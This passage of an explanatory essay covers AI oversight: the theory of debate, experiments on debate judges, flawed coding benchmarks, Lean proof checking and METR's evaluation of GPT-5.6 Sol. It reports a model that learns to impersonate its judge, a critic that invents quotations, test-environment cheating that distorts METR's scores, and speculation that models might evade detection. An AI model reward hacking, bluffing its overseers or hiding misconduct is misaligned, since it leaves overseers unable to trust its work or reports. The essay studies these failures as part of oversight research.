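The theorem assumes a judge that is always right about the final statement, however persuasive the losing side was. Real judges make mistakes, so Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The judge also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. For example, a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

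The debaters have to play optimally, which can take unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, the critic must know the true count in each half, and for n-bit numbers the best known method takes about 2^(n/2) steps. The debaters must also remain opponents. Two copies of one model might cooperate to deceive the judge, which the theorem rules out by making the game zero-sum.

Training has to produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues hope that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, will approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that training stays near this equilibrium and that the resulting systems are about as capable as ones trained without debate.

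After training, the system can answer questions without debating. The advisory firm receives a finished agent, so it would have to trust the developer's account of the training or run its own debates with another model as critic.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power hides a serious problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem using an example from a 2020 post by Beth Barnes.

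Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and the proposer claims that x is prime. Both debaters can quickly test that this is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The proposer divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but the critic can only guess which one to dispute. If the proposer divides the chosen range into ten again, and does the same in a third round, the critic has a one in a thousand chance of picking the range that contains the factor all three times.

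This is an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that it contains a flaw, but neither can find the flaw in feasible time. The judge could run the quick test in this example, but in general has no such shortcut. The judge also cannot just believe a critic who reports a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could report the same about a sound argument.

Barnes found that obfuscated arguments emerged in experiments without anyone designing them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls them the primary failure mode for its claim that a debate reaches the same result as a full examination of the argument. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), questioning separate copies of each debater, known as cross-examination, extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.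 The paper notes that obfuscated arguments remain a problem even with cross-examination.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to require the proposer to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a computation of T steps, some of which require human judgement. For example, the computation might follow a plan for reviewing medical studies that includes questions such as "does this study contain a clear flaw?" Standard single-prover proofs can fail when a computation consults human judgement, so the paper uses two competing provers.

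When a person would always answer the same question in the same way, the protocol has three steps:

1. The proposer writes a complete record of the computation.
2. The critic points to one step as wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, asking for a human judgement if the step depends on one.

The critic can always find an error because it can carry out each step itself, predicting what people would say. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a computation of T steps, the honest side needs on the order of T log T steps, while the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. In the factoring example, the proposer can't make the argument because it would have to write down a check of every possible factor, which means about 2¹⁰²⁴ entries for a 2,048-bit number.

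The verifier doesn't read the whole record, so the proposer might change it after hearing the objection. Cross-examination prevents this by questioning copies of the debaters that can't communicate with one another. With a language model, removing the earlier messages before asking is enough.

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol for judgements that vary:

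1. At each step, the proposer states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. The debaters jointly draw a random number, which neither controls, to decide which answer the computation continues with.
3. The critic may stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability.
4. The verifier then collects many human answers to that one question and rules against the proposer if the share of yes answers is too far from the stated probability.

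Suppose the proposer excludes a study and estimates a 75% probability that people would find it flawed. If the critic objects, the proposer wins only if about three quarters of the people asked agree that the study is flawed.

This protocol accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, and repetition widens the gap. It also requires that small errors in individual judgements have only a limited effect on the final answer. If each judgement's probability shifts by at most d, the final answer's probability must shift by less than K times d. The number of human judgements needed grows with K².

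A constant number of answers can still be large. With its published constants, the protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question when K = 1, because the verifier has to detect an error of one part in 600. A tighter analysis might reduce this number a lot. When the result depends on every step, K can also be as large as about T, and the protocol then saves nothing.

The protocol's other drawback is that it requires a complete record of the work. A system that writes software would have to document every part of its code thoroughly enough for a person with enough time to confirm that it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable system may perform computations for which no such record exists. They also assume that the debaters predict human judgement accurately, and they leave open what happens when human judgement itself is wrong.

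### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the short debate of the original proposal but gives the critic a different task. The critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. It states how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes.
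2. The prover supports the current claim with a small number q of subclaims. It also states whether the estimator's probability for that claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the subclaims, which specifies how likely every combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from this distribution and works out whether the current claim would be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
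5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues with that one. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

In the factoring example, the estimator runs the quick test and assigns zero probability to the claim that x is prime. When the prover presents ten ranges, the estimator answers that exactly one contains a factor, with each range equally likely. It therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but all ten together no chance, which agrees with its first answer. Suppose the next round is the last, and the prover picks a range and says that 90% is too low. The prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, it would have to identify the range that contains the factor.

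Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed prover, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computing power can keep the prover from gaining much by dishonesty. An honest prover can also win against every estimator, because the rewards grow from round to round. An estimator may give false probabilities for a while, but eventually it must give correct ones or a human judgement contradicts it, and the prover's reward then exceeds all its earlier losses.

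The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that may come up, and its argument must be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, if 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, the majority disappears only if at least ten of the 40 are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 40ε, so the chance that at least ten are wrong is at most 4ε, and ρ is 4. A chain of 40 deductions fails if any one of them does. The probability of that can be as high as 40ε, so its ρ is 40, even if every deduction is correct.

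The protocol rejects any claim that has no stable argument, even if the claim is true. An honest estimator can still defeat a false argument that is unstable, so the resulting errors are rejections of true claims. A firm might lose good advice that depends on a long calculation, for example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability condition because, they argue, people should distrust arguments that depend on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements.

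The protocol can still require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers also shrinks with the depth d of the argument, in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1), which is about one in 4.2 million when ρ = 4 and d = 10. The estimator's average error has to be smaller still, and the bound on the estimator's size grows with the inverse square of this error.

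An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main proof of the theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the separate probability of each subclaim. Developers would have to train the two sides so that the estimator adapts to the prover, because the proof constructs an estimator for a prover whose strategy is already fixed.

### An overseer that knows whatever the system knows

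Both protocols establish whether a particular claim is true. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano asks for much more. He wants an overseer that is at least as well informed about everything as the system it oversees. If the firm's agent has learned which clients rarely complain, the overseer should know this too, even if the agent never mentions it. Juba and Sudan's universal user doesn't need to know everything the system knows.

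Christiano finds out what the overseer believes by asking it. The system may answer dishonestly or not answer questions at all, so he instead considers every reasonable way to attribute beliefs to it. For a chess program, one way is to assume that it is trying to win, then work out what it must believe to choose the moves it does.

He then compares the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of an onlooker. Let E be the onlooker's expectations, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ the system's. The overseer *dominates* the system if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

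E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The onlooker keeps trusting the overseer's beliefs over the agent's, whatever it learns about either. If the overseer puts the chance that a fund will fail at 70% and the agent puts it at 40%, an onlooker who hears both figures still puts it at 70%.

No fixed overseer can dominate every system, because some systems will always be more sophisticated than it is. Christiano therefore lets the overseer, A[C], depend on the system C. The overseer may depend only on C's complexity, or it may have access to C's internals and training. A family of overseers is *ascription universal* if A[C] dominates C for every C. An onlooker would then not expect any system to succeed in tricking its overseer. A system might still succeed, because the definition concerns what the onlooker expects.

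Nobody has proved that debate, or any other known method, meets this demand in general. One obstacle is the definition, which Christiano calls preliminary. He hasn't specified which ways of attributing beliefs are reasonable, and that depends on the onlooker. A debate that Alice judges can't be universal for somebody who knows things that Alice doesn't.

The theorems about debate are also too narrow. Theorem 1 applies to questions with a formal judge and doesn't show that people can follow every kind of reasoning that works. A trained network may recognise something reliably because training selected a rule that worked, even if the network contains no argument that a person could check. Doubly-efficient debate requires such an argument, and prover-estimator debate requires a stable one. The gap between what debaters know and what they can show a judge is even clearer with an obfuscated argument,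 where both debaters know that the claim is false but can't show this to the judge in the original form of debate.

Christiano also considers methods based on HCH, a thought experiment in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. He doubts that any idealised version would work if people had to handle arbitrarily complex inputs, so he would restrict what they see. He thinks that practical versions of debate and HCH, with realistic training, are not plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

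### Experiments: how much depends on the task

Irving and colleagues first tried debate on handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Experiments with text gave less consistent results. In 2022, Parrish and others found that short debates between people didn't significantly help judges answer questions about a long passage. In 2024, Khan and others found that debate between stronger language models did help weaker judges when only the debaters could see the passage. Kenton and others found much weaker and more mixed effects that year when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Part of the benefit in the hidden-passage experiments may therefore come from debaters quoting useful text, which wouldn't show that the judge can evaluate a difficult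 argument.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with three other games between an overseer and a more capable opponent. They had many language models play both roles and fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, measured by Elo ratings. Elo is the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher scores about ten points in eleven games. From these lines they calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, allowing a chain of overseers in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one:

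| Game | The overseer's task | Calculated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help fellow players identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore close to no oversight. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability on TruthfulQA, the main set of questions, while debaters did not become better at winning. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither side improved much with ability. Engels and colleagues also instructed the models to deceive, and the resulting behaviour may not resemble that of a trained adversary.

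Debate should be easier to judge when a critic can offer concrete evidence, such as an input for which a program gives the wrong output. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found, in a small sample, that human judges were more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence. This does not show how well debate would work on a question such as whether a letter misleads a client, where there may be no decisive fact.

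### Experiments: how much depends on the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) kept the information equal and varied the models. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In one of the two conditions compared, a critic from the same model as the proposer also gave its opinion. The gain is how much the critic changed the judge's accuracy, scored from 0 to 100 with equal weight given to recognising right and wrong answers.

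| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

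Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Neither the judge's ability to solve the problems nor the type of task explains this pattern. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique was enough. With only five pairs, this explanation of when debate helps is still a hypothesis, and Elasky and colleagues can't fully separate it from the models' general ability.

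The firm could run the same check before relying on debate. It would need cases with known answers to test whether the critic does better than its employees and whether the employees verify what the critic tells them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with judges, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words.

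Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, only modestly better than chance. Their accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one of the statements. When the question after the debate was about a related point instead, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant. Groups did better when they used weighted voting, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

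The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In discussions among identical AI judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. When the judges were different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often, so a panel of copies is a poor substitute for independent opinions.

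A weak judge may also do better when the two models collaborate instead of competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of advising models.

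*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate for its original purpose, to train a model, whereas the judges above all evaluated finished models. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rewarded the solutions it judged correct. Without a critic, the stronger model soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

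The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when a critic earned reward by convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the known answers. Accuracy also didn't collapse after the peak, which matters more than the extra two points because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

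The judge remained the weak point. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic won almost every debate because its long arguments impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that training with debate will teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply made the verdicts more reliable, although this hadn't helped with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals don't matter may therefore not apply to training with a very weak judge.

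In a further test, the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately when its reward depended on the known answers, but it made only slow progress when it had to convince the judge of the truth. Evidently, the critic found it much easier to recognise a wrong solution than to persuade this judge.

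## AI work judged by tests, proof checkers and evaluators

Developers use programs to judge much AI work because a long argument or an invented quotation doesn't influence a program's verdict. Tests run the code that a model has written, and a proof checker examines every step of a proof. For long tasks, people still have to decide some of what counts as success. Each of these judges can accept bad work, which would make it unsafe as a sensing function, or reject good work, which would make it unviable.

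### Software tests

Suppose the advisory firm's agent writes a program that calculates clients' fees. A test runs the program for one client who owes 4,310 euros and checks that it returns this amount. Tests cover only a sample of possible clients, so they have the limits of any sample. Tests can also be wrong, and in 2026 OpenAI published two audits of how often this happens in widely used test collections.

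SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from the history of 12 open-source projects. In each case, someone reported a fault or a missing feature, and a programmer changed the code to deal with it. A model receives the report and the old code and must write its own change without seeing the tests used to check it. These include tests that the old code fails, which should pass once the problem is solved, and tests that it already passes, which should still pass afterwards. The model succeeds only if its change passes all of them.

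In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500. These were the problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems:

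- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details of the solution that the description doesn't specify.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% have other flaws.

One problem concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The task is to make the diagrams show the types that programmers have declared for their data. The original solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import, but that name isn't in the problem description. If a model solves the problem without creating a function with that name, the test file stops with an error before checking any diagrams.

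In another problem, the original programmer fixed three faults in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI picked problems that a model tended to fail, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole collection. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

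Models can pass some of the flawed tests if they have seen the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly call for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter in training, from the project's later history. The resulting code may be correct, but the tests would reject equally good code from a programmer who hadn't seen the solution. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the problems in training, and recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro.

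This audit was poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad work, because such tests make a problem look solved and the audit covered only problems with many failures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post published on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports an audit of 100 random problems from SWE-bench Pro. The most common flaw was that tests were too lenient, and many barely checked the required feature.

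In July, OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two further reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the total). In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share may be higher.

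The two reviews differed most on tests that pass incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The score doesn't show whether the model met a lenient test, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution.

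Many of the flaws exist because programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to allow for every other correct solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new problems and tests specifically for evaluating models.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When a proof applies this function, Lean's *kernel*, a small program that checks finished proofs, confirms that the input is a proof of P and not of a similar statement. The kernel checks every step in this way, down to the definitions and basic rules of logic, and accepts the proof only if the result is exactly the stated theorem.

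The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. As in an interactive proof, the guarantee comes from the check, so a deceptive model has no better chance of proving a false statement than an honest one. This assumes that the kernel has no bugs, and keeping it small makes bugs easier to find. Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add their own assumptions, so whoever receives a proof has to confirm that it contains neither.

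The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is what anyone meant to prove. Suppose the firm wants a proof that its payment program never overdraws an account. Someone writes this in Lean as "the balance minus the transfer is at least zero" and represents both amounts as natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so subtraction stops at zero, and 100 − 150 is 0. The statement is true of every transfer, including one of 150 euros from an account that holds 100. The kernel would correctly accept a proof, but the proof wouldn't rule out overdrafts. The firm needed to prove that each transfer is no larger than the balance.

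New problems for the public leaderboard run by Lean go through careful review before they join the benchmark, while a program verifies the solutions automatically.

Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results with Lean proofs. The document is 249 pages long, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel and wants to know only whether the results are true can skip the arguments and study the formal statements and the definitions they use. The definitions need as much care as the statements, because a mistake in one changes the meaning of every statement that relies on it.

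### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model produced them, and they fall into 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that most results each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

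For the rest, somebody has to read the argument. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, so OpenAI withdrew all three the day after release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but that figure counts only those in which people found something to correct within a few days.

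Later independent checks cover only small parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about results without a Lean proof. These are expert impressions, and nobody appears to have published an error rate for a random sample. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release hasn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

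Unclear writing makes a proof harder to check. Melissa Lee of Monash University said that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A correct proof is of little use to readers who can't follow it or run it through a proof checker.

A developer's confidence is a poor substitute for either kind of check. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems set by specialists. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of its ten attempts probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

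Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That first announcement would have left out most of the errors, but also every correct result that still lacked a formal proof. Amit and colleagues' trained models had the same problem on a small scale, because many of their correct answers came without an accepted proof.

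Formalising a proof can take less time than finding it. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). The time will vary for other results, since some fields need definitions that nobody has yet written in Lean.

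### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

The Navier–Stokes solution announced in September 2026 consisted of a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two don't match, so the acceptance of the Lean proof by Lean's kernel doesn't establish that the paper is right.

They first demonstrate the problem with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked it to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem is true, but the proof the chatbot was supposed to translate is still wrong.

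One lemma (an intermediate result) in OpenAI's paper bounds the size of a function and its derivatives by the size of another function and its derivatives. The paper's bound uses four more derivatives of the second function than of the first. The corresponding Lean theorem uses five more, so it is weaker, and it has a different proof. In another case, the paper and the Lean code contain different bounds that are hard to compare.

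Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

If the formal statement is right, the mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It does matter to a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound elsewhere, because the Lean theorem doesn't establish that bound.

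Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical texts into Lean is harder in general than the halting problem, because it involves resolving ambiguities. Like the undecidability results about code, this limit applies to a procedure that must work for every text. A mathematician can still compare one theorem with its formal version and ask the author about anything unclear.

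### Three scores for one model

Some tasks take a person many hours and don't specify how to do the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses tasks of different lengths to estimate a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can run for two hours.

METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In some runs, the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended on how it counted those runs:

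| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. An invented example shows why the scoring rule matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, fails two without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first rate suggests a horizon below 20 hours, and the other two suggest one above it.

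None of the rules shows what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it would have failed every time, which may understate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it may not be able to do. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but the remaining runs may not be typical. In this case, it also left METR with no data for several long tasks important to the estimate, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval, whose upper end is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

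METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A standard rule prevents an evaluator from choosing whichever result looks best, but it doesn't make the result reliable, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. All three also depend on detecting cheating, since a run with undetected cheating counts as an ordinary success.

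METR still had to say whether the model was dangerously capable. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on evidence from the model's developer.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review was about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

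A future model with fewer detected cases of cheating wouldn't necessarily be more trustworthy. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI's monitoring would also detect more serious problems. If later models appear to misbehave much less, they may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR says telling these apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

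### How much of the goal is written down

A Lean statement contains everything the proof has to establish. People may dispute whether it was the right statement, but they can do so before anyone looks for a proof. Software tests specify the goal only for certain inputs, and in SWE-bench they also include accidental details of one programmer's solution. METR's tasks come with rules, but those rules don't determine what breaking one implies about a model's ability. That depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what the model can do honestly or what it can achieve by any means.

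A wrong verdict also does more harm in some uses than in others. If the firm tests its fee program before using it, a test that is too strict wastes some of a programmer's time, while one that is too lenient may lead to clients paying the wrong fees. When a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, rejecting good work can be the more serious mistake, because it makes the model look less capable than it is, and the developer may then release it with too few safeguards. OpenAI warns that faulty evaluations can distort the arguments developers make for a model's safety.

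In mathematics, the main harm in accepting a false result is that others build on it, as the two dependent manuscripts did. Avoiding this often means a long wait if nobody has formalised the proof. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before it is released.

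The advisory firm could use all three kinds of judge. It could ask for a Lean proof that its payment program never transfers more than the balance, and it could use tests for the fee program. To find out whether the agent steers clients toward bad products, the firm would need people to review the agent's conversations and decide which advice was misleading. Those reviewers will meet borderline cases, and the firm should decide how to count them before it sees the agent's results.
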